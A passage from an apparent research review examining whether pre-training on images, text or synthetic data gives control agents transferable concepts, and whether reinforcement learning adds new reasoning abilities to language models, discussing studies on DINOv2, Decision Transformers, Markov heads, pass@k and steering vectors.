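DINOv2 therefore helped both kinds of agent, while MAE, another encoder trained on images, did not. The comparisons do not fully isolate the encoder's effect. For example, TD-MPC2 received three small frames when trained from scratch but features of one larger frame when it used DINOv2.

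Srivastava and colleagues offer three possible reasons why Schneider and colleagues found no such benefit, and tested none of them:

- the properties that changed in the earlier study also varied during training, so agents trained from scratch could learn to ignore them;
- its simulated scenes looked less like photographs of real rooms;
- its frozen features reached the rest of the agent through a single linear layer.

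Results from the other two studies make the first explanation the most likely. When Jones and colleagues changed only the objects and their positions, which had also varied during training, the encoder trained from scratch still did best. The ranking changed when they introduced a new table texture, a kind of change the agents had never seen. Their robot-arm task came from the same family of simulators as some of Schneider and colleagues' tasks, so realistic images can't be the whole explanation. The linear layer is the least likely cause, because Schneider and colleagues found that replacing it with several nonlinear layers made a negligible difference. Training agents on several table textures and testing them on a new one would test the first explanation directly.

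### Recognising the same bed in a different style

Srivastava and colleagues also replaced the goal object with another of the same type, such as a different bed. This change affects few pixels, but it tests whether the agent has a concept of a bed or has only learned what one bed looks like. Success fell from 0.94 to 0.58 for PPO trained from scratch, while all the agents with frozen encoders stayed at 0.82 or above.

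The model-based agents trained from scratch also stayed at 0.82 or above, which weakens the evidence that the pre-trained agents inherited a broader concept of the object from pre-training. The agents trained from scratch may have learned a broader concept without photographs, or remembered where the object was, since its position never changed. Moving the new bed to another room would distinguish between these explanations, because an agent that recognises beds should look for it there, while one that remembers the route should go to the old place.

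Pre-trained features didn't stop the agents from relying on irrelevant details either. Changing only the walls, floors and ceilings reduced average success across all agent types from 0.94 to 0.66. Even TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 fell to 0.89. Some agents may have used these surfaces to work out where they were, which would be reasonable in a house where they never change.

### When frozen features are no better than a random start

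*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen, fine-tuned and randomly initialised encoders in a small robot policy (48.9 million parameters) that learned by imitation. The encoder divides each camera image into 256 patches, and a resampler compresses them into 48 tokens, each a list of numbers, before the policy chooses its movements. The instruction given to the robot influences what the resampler selects.

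The researchers tested each policy 50 times on each of 40 simulated tasks. They also trained a probe to predict the demonstrated movements from the visual tokens.

| Encoder | Training on the tasks | Success | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 transformer | Fine-tuned | 97.0% | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 transformer | Frozen | 77.2% | 0.24 |
| Random transformer | Trained end to end | 78.1% | 0.59 |
| ImageNet ResNet | Fine-tuned | 74.5% | 0.73 |
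| Random ResNet | Trained end to end | 82.1% | 0.54 |

Pre-training helped, since the fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder did 18.9 percentage points better than the random one. But it did not give the policy ready-made features for these tasks, because freezing the encoder lowered performance by 19.8 points. DINOv2 must therefore have provided something that became useful only with further training.

That could have been knowledge about objects. For example, DINOv2 might already represent the edge of a cup and the tips of a gripper, so that fine-tuning only had to bring out the distance between them. This would resemble MSR Jump, where the information was present but the agent could not easily use it. A random encoder would have had to learn both the objects and the relation from limited demonstrations.

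But DINOv2 could also have been a better starting point for optimisation. Vision transformers often need many images to learn properties that convolutional networks have by design, such as treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Pre-training might have taught the model these general properties without teaching it any concept of a cup. Both explanations predict the same three success rates. Starting the transformer from rescaled random weights, as Raghu and colleagues did with image classifiers, would show how much of the gain came from the scale of the weights alone. Probing for the positions of the cup and the gripper before and after fine-tuning would test the first explanation more directly.

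The ResNet with ImageNet weights did worse than the one with random weights, so pre-trained weights are not always a good starting point. Chen and colleagues think the difference lies in DINOv2's training, which encourages detailed features for each patch. They acknowledge that they would need a transformer pre-trained on labelled photographs to separate the effect of this training from that of pre-training in general. They also trained every policy with the same random seed, so the results don't show how much success varies between runs.

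The probe scores do not reliably predict success either. The frozen transformer and the random one had nearly the same success rate, although their probe scores were 0.24 and 0.59. Pre-training the ResNet raised its score from 0.54 to 0.73 but lowered its success rate. A probe that predicts recorded movements well on average may still miss small errors that can make a robot drop an object or move into positions the demonstrations never covered.

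DINOv2's own features may still have contained the information, despite the frozen encoder's low score. The probe read the tokens after compression, so the resampler may have failed to pick out what the policy needed. In *Patch Policy* (2026), policies trained by imitation on frozen features that covered every patch succeeded in 94 to 98 per cent of attempts on LIBERO Goal, one of the four groups of tasks that Chen and colleagues used. The two studies used different policies and specified the goals differently, so their results are not directly comparable. But the *Patch Policy* result shows that frozen features can be good enough for these tasks, so a failure with a frozen encoder may come from the way the rest of the policy uses its features.

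### Detail and abstraction

All of Chen and colleagues' ResNet and transformer policies could identify the task with 100 per cent accuracy, even when they often failed to carry it out. On LIBERO Goal, the policy with the ImageNet ResNet succeeded in only 37.0 per cent of attempts. Evidently, a policy can identify a task involving a bowl and still be unable to place the gripper on the bowl's rim.

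Yuan and colleagues had faced a similar problem when choosing which part of their ResNet to use. The network has four groups of convolutional layers, which they call layers 1 to 4. They froze the encoder, trained reinforcement learning agents on the features from one group at a time, and measured the agents' scores when the scene's appearance changed.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
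|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, walk | 840 | 884 | 845 | 306 |
| Walking robot, stand | 953 | 964 | 957 | 625 |
| Running robot | 366 | 369 | 294 | 111 |

The feature maps in layer 1 were full of edges and corners. Layer 2 kept the outline of the robot's body but dropped many irrelevant details, while layer 4 was too abstract to show the robot's pose. The researchers conclude that control needs a compromise between low-level detail and high-level meaning. On the running task, layers 1 and 2 differ in performance by less than the variation between runs, so the clearest result is that layer 4 performs poorly.

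The categories that ImageNet teaches, such as "dog" or "chair", would most likely appear in layer 4. If such concepts were the main thing that agents gained from photographs, layer 4 should have been among the most useful layers. In Pong, De la Cruz and colleagues found instead that copying higher layers improved learning, but their encoder had been trained on the same game and the agents could fine-tune it.

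Encoders trained on text as well as images don't have a clear advantage either. Schneider and colleagues found that training with language was not necessary for good performance in unfamiliar scenes. In *Patch Policy*, SigLIP 2, which was trained to match images with text, did worse than encoders trained on images alone. The researchers suspect that this training made SigLIP 2 better at capturing meaning but worse at preserving geometric detail.

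Abstraction may not be the only problem with layer 4, because the deeper layers of a ResNet also have coarser feature maps. In the standard design, neighbouring cells lie 4 pixels apart in layer 1 and 32 pixels apart in layer 4. An agent could fail because the features encode the wrong things, or because they encode the right things but not their precise positions.

*Patch Policy* shows how much the loss of position can matter by itself. It compares policies that use the same frozen image features, either kept separate for each patch or averaged over the whole image. Averaging made no difference on LIBERO Goal, but in a task that involved moving cubes to their goals, it reduced the average number of cubes placed from 1.73 to 0.21. Because both versions used the same encoder, the drop came from losing information about where objects were rather than from the features becoming more abstract.

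## Text pre-training for control tasks: knowledge or a good starting point

Unlike photographs, which show some of the objects a robot handles, encyclopaedia articles have nothing obvious in common with the joint angles of a simulated robot. Yet researchers reported in 2022 that pre-training on Wikipedia improved the control of such robots. If the benefit came from knowledge in the text, replacing the text with meaningless sequences should remove it. Another group made this replacement and found that the benefit increased.

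### Control as sequence prediction

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and does not act in the environment during training. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats this as a problem of sequence prediction. It represents a trajectory as

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s is a state, a is an action and R̂ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. If an agent earns rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2.

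The transformer learns to predict each action from the current state, the current return-to-go and a limited number of earlier steps. For simulated robots, training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. This resembles behaviour cloning, except that the network also learns which actions tend to go with high returns and which with low ones. To get good behaviour, the user gives the network a high target return, such as 3,600 for the one-legged robot Hopper.

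A language model is also a transformer that predicts the next item in a sequence. To reuse one for control, researchers remove the layer that turns words into lists of numbers and add new layers for returns, states and actions. The new layers start with random weights, while the rest of the network keeps the weights it learned from text.

### What Wikipedia added

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained ChibiT, a small language model the same size as the original Decision Transformer, on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned ChibiT and three larger pre-trained models on recordings of three simulated robots, with three datasets for each robot. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert agent.

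| Starting weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random (Decision Transformer) | 74.7 |
| Wikipedia (ChibiT) | 78.3 |
| GPT-2, a larger language model | 80.1 |
| Text encoder of CLIP | 76.3 |
| ImageGPT, trained to predict images pixel by pixel | 3.7 |

ChibiT also came within two points of its best score in 36 to 48 minutes, while the Decision Transformer took about three hours. In four Atari games, both language models averaged slightly higher scores than the Decision Transformer, though in Breakout the variation between runs was much larger than the difference.

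Reid and colleagues suggested that language and trajectories share some underlying structure that images lack when they are flattened into a sequence of pixels. But almost half of ChibiT's total gain came from one of the nine datasets, which recorded a half-trained Hopper. The researchers ran each of their models only three times and took the Decision Transformer's scores from its original paper. They timed ChibiT with their own code and the Decision Transformer with its original code, so the software may account for some of the difference in speed.

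They also froze ChibiT's transformer layers and trained only the layers that handle returns, states and actions. The score fell from 82.1 to 57.7 on the medium-quality Hopper data, and from 43.3 to 26.4 on the equivalent data for HalfCheetah, a running robot. The text-trained weights therefore needed further training on the control data to reach the higher scores. A test of a frozen transformer with random weights would have shown whether text pre-training contributed to the remaining performance.

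### Comparing networks with CKA

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, examined the internals of these networks. He compared GPT-2, ImageGPT and a transformer with GPT-2's design but random weights, each before and after training on the control data. For text, this covers all four combinations of with or without pre-training and before or after control training. GPT-2 clearly beat the network trained from scratch only on Hopper, by 79.5 to 67.7. On the other two robots, the scores differed by 0.2 points.

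To measure how far training changed each layer, Takagi used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each activation, and let Y be the same kind of table for another layer or another stage of training. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each table has only one column, CKA is the squared correlation between them. With more columns, it measures whether inputs that have similar activations in X also have similar activations in Y. The result is 1 if the two tables differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

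In both pre-trained networks, CKA between activations before and after fine-tuning was low for almost every layer. The randomly initialized network stayed more similar to its initial state, particularly in its early and middle layers. Takagi concluded that GPT-2's good performance did not come from reusing its pre-trained representations.

This measurement is only indirect evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. Takagi computed CKA on robot data, which reached GPT-2 through new, untrained input layers. The activations before fine-tuning were therefore GPT-2's response to inputs unlike any in its pre-training, and there was no reason for fine-tuning to preserve them. Running GPT-2 on ordinary sentences before and after fine-tuning would show more directly what happened to its knowledge of language.

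Takagi also estimated the mutual information between the activations and the data, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The activations of the network trained from scratch carried more information about both the inputs and the correct actions than GPT-2's did. GPT-2's advantage therefore does not seem to come from fitting the control data more closely, although these estimates used only 100 samples.

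### Gradients and missing context

GPT-2's weights changed much less than its activations. Takagi suggests that the unchanged weights might store useful knowledge from pre-training, but his gradient analysis offers another explanation. Early in training, some pairs of examples pushed the pre-trained networks' weights in more strongly opposed directions than they pushed the randomly initialised network's. Such conflicts make a network harder to train, so small weight changes can be a sign of training difficulty as well as of useful features.

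The gradients may also help explain ImageGPT's failure. The training code limited the overall size of each gradient g by clipping it:

g′ = g × min(1, 0.25 / ‖g‖)

ImageGPT's gradients often reached the clipping limit, and the parameters of a single normalisation layer accounted for most of their size. Clipping shrinks all parts of a gradient by the same factor, so a few very large entries can leave the other weights with almost no update. ImageGPT's poor score may therefore reflect how its weights respond to the training procedure more than whether knowledge of images is useful for control.

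Takagi then tested whether GPT-2 had learned something about using context by training the networks with only the current time step as input. On Hopper, GPT-2 scored 83.7 and the network with random weights scored −0.2. On the other two robots, the networks reached similar final scores, but GPT-2 learned faster. He concluded that pre-training on text had probably given GPT-2 "context-like information" that made up for the missing earlier steps.

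It is hard to see what that information could be, since Wikipedia contains nothing about what this particular robot did a moment ago. Hopper's state includes the positions and speeds of its joints, so a network can control it without seeing the past. The random network therefore seems to have had enough information but failed to learn from it, which a better starting point could prevent.

In another test without context, Takagi put one of GPT-2's 12 blocks of layers into the random network. On Hopper, every block except the second sped up early learning. A block taken from the middle of GPT-2 no longer receives the activations it was trained on, so it is unlikely to be applying knowledge about the world. As further evidence, Takagi reports that the typical distance spanned by GPT-2's attention stayed the same during this training, while the random network's changed. But an input of one time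 step contains only three tokens, so attention could reach back at most two tokens. He also warns that his analysis used a single random seed and few datasets.

### Replacing text with a Markov chain

Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran the most informative control. They replaced Wikipedia with sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their chain had 100 states, which the transformer treated as words. For each state i, they drew a random number uᵢⱼ for every possible next state j and set

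P(j | i) = exp(uᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢₖ)

These probabilities are unrelated to robots or language. If the random numbers lie between 0 and 1, the most likely next state is less than three times as probable as the least likely one, so the sequences are close to noise.

The researchers used a transformer of the same size as ChibiT and added a four-legged robot, for a total of 12 datasets. They trained each type of agent 20 times per dataset and averaged the scores from the end of training.

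| Pre-training | Pre-training updates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.7 |
| None, but 80,000 extra updates on the control data | 0 | 70.7 |
| Wikipedia | 80,000 | 69.9 |
| Tokens drawn independently at random | 20,000 | 71.3 |
| Markov chain | 1,000 | 70.5 |
| Markov chain | 20,000 | 73.6 |

Text pre-training did help a little, raising the average score by 2.2 points. The variation between runs implies a standard error of about 0.4 points for each average, so the gain is probably not due to chance. But half of it came from one Hopper dataset, and on four datasets the agents pre-trained on text did slightly worse than those with no pre-training. When the researchers compared the best score from each run, the gain from text shrank to 0.8 points.

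The text-trained agents had also received 80,000 more total updates. When the agents without pre-training received the same number of extra updates on the control data, they did at least as well. The agents pre-trained on Markov chain data scored higher with fewer total updates, so extra training does not explain their advantage.

The independent random tokens are the most extreme case. No token helps to predict the next, so a network can do no better than give every token the same probability. Pre-training on them still helped about as much as pre-training on Wikipedia, or slightly more. Training a network to repeat the current token also worked better than no pre-training.

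The effect also appears outside transformers. Wang and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning, an offline form of Q-learning, using a plain network with no attention. They pre-trained it to predict the next state in a made-up environment with random transitions. This raised the average score from 78.0 to 84.9, and pre-training on independent random data raised it to 83.7. The researchers think features are unlikely to have transferred and suspect that pre-training made later optimisation smoother.

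### What the control rules out

Pre-training on text changes the scale of a network's weights, the way its attention spreads over a sequence, and the associations it makes between words. Pre-training on Markov chain data can affect the first two but cannot teach the network what any word means. Since Markov chain data produced a larger gain than text, the gain from text is no evidence that the network transferred concepts.

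The control does not prove that text and synthetic data help in the same way. Knowledge from text could in principle have helped, with a worse starting point cancelling out the gain. Showing this would require evidence beyond the score, such as an intervention on a concept that changes how the robot moves, and an explanation of how the agent could use that concept. GPT-2 may well encode what a leg is, but Hopper's input is 11 numbers, with nothing to identify any of them as belonging to a leg.

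Pre-training does not always help. ImageGPT's weights performed very badly here, and in Pong, pre-training on a random player's actions had made a DQN agent worse. Which weights make a good starting point seems to depend on the network and the training method. Testing random weights rescaled to match the pre-trained ones, as Raghu and colleagues did for image classifiers, could show how much of the benefit comes from the scale of the weights alone.

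Later work suggests that pre-training on meaningless data can give a network more than a good scale for its weights. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, pre-trained small transformers on sequences generated by simple rules and found that different rules improved different skills. When they transferred layers separately, most of the benefit often came from the attention layers, though for some rules it came from the feed-forward layers. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses the same kind of transfer with models then trained on language and computer code.

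### Heads that attend to the latest token

If text gave GPT-2 a useful structure rather than useful concepts, we should be able to find that structure. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set the output of each attention head in GPT-2's first layer to zero and measured how much the predicted action changed. Three of the 12 heads affected the action noticeably more than the others. The researchers call them Markov heads because they attend almost entirely to the latest token.

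The reason lies in the heads' weights. If eᵢ and eⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent two tokens, the attention score between them is eᵢAeⱼᵀ, where A combines the head's query and key weights. In a Markov head, the entries on the diagonal of A are positive and much larger on average than the rest. Suppose that the numbers in each e are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The expected score is then

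- σ²(A₁₁ + A₂₂ + …) for a token with itself;
- 0 for a token with any other token.

Each token therefore attends mainly to itself, even when the new input layers are untrained. The Decision Transformer predicts an action from the current state's position in the sequence, so these heads mainly pass on information about the current state.

That is useful for a walking robot, whose next action depends mostly on its current position and speed. It should be harmful when the agent needs to remember. Zhao and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where the agent can observe its position and the goal but not the walls. They also added a small network that learned how much weight to give each head.

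| Task and measure | Trained from scratch | GPT-2 weights | GPT-2 with adjustable heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, score | 67.4 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Walker2d, score | 74.3 | 77.1 | 79.9 |
| Medium maze, steps to goal | 158.7 | 188.0 | 146.3 |
| Large maze, steps to goal | 195.3 | 257.3 | 203.0 |

With GPT-2's weights, the agent took more steps in both mazes, where fewer is better. Making the heads adjustable removed most or all of this harm. When the researchers instead penalised reliance on the Markov heads, the Hopper score fell from 77.4 to 70.8. Penalising three other heads would have shown whether the drop was specific to the Markov heads.

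Two other models trained on text, GPT-J and CLIP's text encoder, had no Markov heads and brought little or no improvement on most of the datasets. This is further evidence that general knowledge of language is not the cause, although the models differ in other ways too.

The Markov heads came from text pre-training, survived fine-tuning and affected behaviour. But attending to the latest token is a way of processing any sequence, not a concept of a robot or a maze.

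These first-layer attention heads are probably only part of the explanation. Takagi found that blocks from deep inside GPT-2 also sped up learning, and conservative Q-learning benefited from synthetic data even though its network has no attention heads. A Markov chain might teach a transformer to attend to the latest token, since only that token helps to predict the next one. This would fit the slightly lower score, 71.8, that Wang and colleagues got from a chain in which each state depended on the previous five. But pre-training on independent random tokens gives a transformer no reason to learn this, and it still produced more than half of the chain's gain.

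### Tasks with words or familiar objects

*Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes substantial gains from LaMo, which freezes a language model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. The gains were largest when rewards were sparse and data limited. Wang and colleagues' results do not show whether synthetic data would match text under those conditions, because their robots earned rewards at every step.

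The case for transferred knowledge is stronger when the task contains language. In *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent written descriptions of its tasks, including the goal and the relevant objects. A language model turned each description into a list of numbers, and training made this list similar to one computed from recordings of the same task. The agent then received descriptions of tasks it had never seen. A language model can represent "open the drawer" and "pull the drawer out" similarly because it has learned from text, and pre-training on data from a Markov chain could not teach it this similarity.

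Success on a new task would still not show that the agent used the task description. The agent can also update its estimate of the task from the states and rewards it observes, and its policy starts from the same language model, which could help for reasons unrelated to meaning. Researchers could test whether the agent uses the words at all by giving it the description of a different task, and whether it uses their meaning by rephrasing the description in words absent from the control data. Meaningless pre-training would be a poor comparison for language models trained to reason using rewards, because without language they could not read the question.

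Pre-trained concepts can also be useful when a task involves familiar objects, but the synthetic control is still needed. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) briefly trained vision transformers on sequences from formal grammars, which contain no images, before training them on photographs. Using 1 per cent of the training budget for this improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.7 per cent, mainly through changes in the later layers. A benefit in later layers is therefore not a reliable sign of high-level concepts. Testing an encoder pre-trained only on formal grammars in Chen and colleagues' robot policy would show how much of DINOv2's advantage over a random encoder required images.

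## Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Today's most capable agents are language models, pre-trained on text and then trained with reinforcement learning. They receive their tasks in words, whereas a simulated robot receives joint readings, so language models can apply concepts from text directly. A language model can describe a triangle or a tree before reinforcement learning, so those concepts almost certainly came from pre-training. It is still an open question whether reinforcement learning adds new ways of reasoning or mainly makes the model use its existing abilities more reliably.

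Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out a solution to a maths or programming problem. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, with no separate reward for the intermediate steps.

### Why there is no agent trained from scratch

A language model with random weights would almost never earn a reward. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the correct answer is ten tokens long, picking tokens at random gives it a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing that answer. A Pong agent has far fewer possible actions, so it wins an occasional point even when it moves at random. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) say this difference makes it nearly impossible to train a language model from scratch with reward.

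Researchers compare a model after reinforcement learning with its base model, the pre-trained model it started from. They also compare it with distilled models, which are trained with supervised learning to reproduce a stronger model's solutions. Alternatively, researchers can pre-train a small model on data they control completely, so that they know which skills the data contained.

Distilled models are easy to confuse with models trained by reinforcement learning, because both write long solutions and check their own work. DeepSeek-R1 learned through reinforcement learning, but the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill models learned by copying its solutions. Experiments on the distilled models therefore can't show directly how reinforcement learning changes a model.

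### Measuring what a model can reach with pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 2 per cent, its pass@16 is 28 per cent and its pass@256 is about 99 per cent. A model that fails a problem on nearly every attempt may therefore still be able to solve it.

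In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50 per cent.

The measure can show when training makes a model far more useful but reduces the number of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 60 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 2 to 30 per cent, while average pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

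### Base models catch up with enough attempts

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families, on maths, programming and image-based problems. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths and tested it on 821 new problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

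On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 maths competition, the base model eventually solved 23, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. But a distilled model did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested, as expected if it had learned new methods from its teacher.

Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The same trend appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

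They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found that these solutions resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write. This is a more direct test of whether the reasoning was new, but it covered only two problems.

The results are strong evidence that this kind of training often fails to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They are weaker evidence about concepts, because pass@k only measures whether a model reaches correct answers, and two models could solve the same problem by different methods.

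### Problems that give no signal

The way many of these models learn helps explain the result. GRPO, a common algorithm, makes a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight, this happens 85 per cent of the time for a problem with a 2 per cent chance of success, and 99 per cent of the time for one with a 0.1 per cent chance.

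They tried to overcome this by finding problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 such problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

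The gain shows that a model can move beyond its earlier limit, but reward alone didn't produce it. The model may have learned the new methods from the teacher's solutions, and reinforcement learning may then have made it use them more often.

### Longer training and agents that act in several turns

Other researchers think the limit comes from how models are usually trained. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia made the best-known argument for this view in ProRL (2025). They argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026).

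*KARL* (2026) makes a similar claim for an agent that acts over several turns instead of writing a single answer. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. *KARL* interprets this to mean that the agent learned things the base model had not.

Sixteen attempts are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose that training raises the chance of success on a problem from 2 to 30 per cent. The trained agent's pass@2 is then 51 per cent, while the base model's pass@16 is only 28 per cent. Yet the base model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. The agent may have learned something new, but making existing solutions more likely would give the same result.

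### New combinations of old skills

Reward could also teach a model to combine skills it already has. In experiments published in 2025, Yuan and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied image encoders) tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. For example, a model might be able to reverse a string and to double each letter, but not to reverse a string and then double each letter of the result. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes their main finding as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach such combinations. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that the learned behaviour can transfer to new settings, and concludes that making existing solutions more likely can't explain every gain from reinforcement learning.

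The same paper describes a limit on this kind of learning. In other experiments, reinforcement learning mostly helped models carry out solutions they could already find, while weak planning limited their performance on less familiar problems. Models that initially lacked useful reasoning habits also improved less under identical training. Two base models with similar scores may therefore improve by very different amounts when trained with the same rewards.

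### A small model with a known history

It is hard to tell whether a commercial language model lacked a skill before reinforcement learning or just rarely showed it. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pre-training a transformer from random weights on an artificial game. A rule such as b → dff lets the model replace b with dff, or dff with b. The pre-training data contained only steps that applied one rule at a time.

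The researchers then gave the model longer strings and rewarded it for contracting each one to the correct letter. It had at most 256 tokens per attempt. On the harder problems, even the shortest solution with one rule per step was too long, so the model needed shortcuts. Because they knew every rule, they could check each shortcut and sort it into one of three groups:

- a macro contraction does several steps in sequence, such as bae → a, which combines ae → c and bc → a;
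- a parallel contraction does independent steps at once, such as dffae → bc;
- a spurious contraction does not follow from the rules.

Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 10 of the 16 easiest problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at single-rule steps. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, the model was mostly reusing macros it had found earlier, which suggests that it had learned a stable set of procedures rather than succeeding by chance each time.

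Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts, worked faster at first but then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. GRPO avoids some of these invalid shortcuts by learning from failures as well as successes. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and five of the failures. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The total for attempts containing the shortcut is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so training tends to make the shortcut rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the success, including its shortcut.

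This is the clearest evidence that reward can produce procedures that were not in the pre-training data. But the hardest problems were hard because of the token limit, and the base model might solve some of them one rule at a time with more tokens. Failing 1,024 times also doesn't prove that success was impossible, because a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt would fail all 1,024 attempts about 90 per cent of the time.

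When the researchers varied the pre-training data, shortcuts emerged only if pre-training had organised the single-rule steps into sequences that reinforcement learning could later compress. They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model could produce valid shortened solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables, and on one type of problem that had never required them during training.

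### A direction that triggers backtracking

Other researchers have looked for existing concepts inside the models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled model built from it.

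They collected solutions that the distilled model wrote to 300 problems and used another language model to mark where it backtracked. They then ran the base model on the same text and calculated a direction

v = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation overall)

using positions about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of course. Adding v to the distilled model's activations in layer 10 reliably made it backtrack more. It worked about as well as a direction calculated from the distilled model's own activations. Neither direction ever made the base model backtrack.

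The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Some similarity is expected between a model and its fine-tuned copy, so the steering result is better evidence of reuse. Directions for other reasoning steps had much less effect. Adding random noise also increased the number of "Wait" tokens, but by less than adding v did.

The direction had little direct effect on the score of the word "wait", so it did not simply make that word more likely. The base model may represent something like doubt about the previous step, and further training may have linked this to a change of approach, but Ward and colleagues suggest only that the direction captures some more abstract concept. The direction was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, so they think it is one of several signals involved in backtracking.

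This experiment resembles the test proposed for the Sokoban agent, in which a researcher finds an encoding before fine-tuning and uses it to change the agent's behaviour afterwards. In this experiment, the encoding came from pre-training and still affected the model after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning was distillation, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning reuses concepts in the same way.

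### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They used four Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models trained with reinforcement learning, four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with supervised training, and QwQ-32B, which had supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

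For each reasoning model, the researchers averaged its activations over each sentence in its solutions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each set of activations using a few features from a learned list. With 5 to 15 features, the autoencoder grouped the sentences into broad categories of reasoning. For each category, the researchers trained a direction that pushed the base model's next token towards the reasoning model's.

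The hybrid model combines the base model and the reasoning model. At each position, both models predict the next token, and the hybrid writes that token if they agree. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to choose a category, and the hybrid adds that category's direction to the base model's activations before the base model writes the token.

The measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes:

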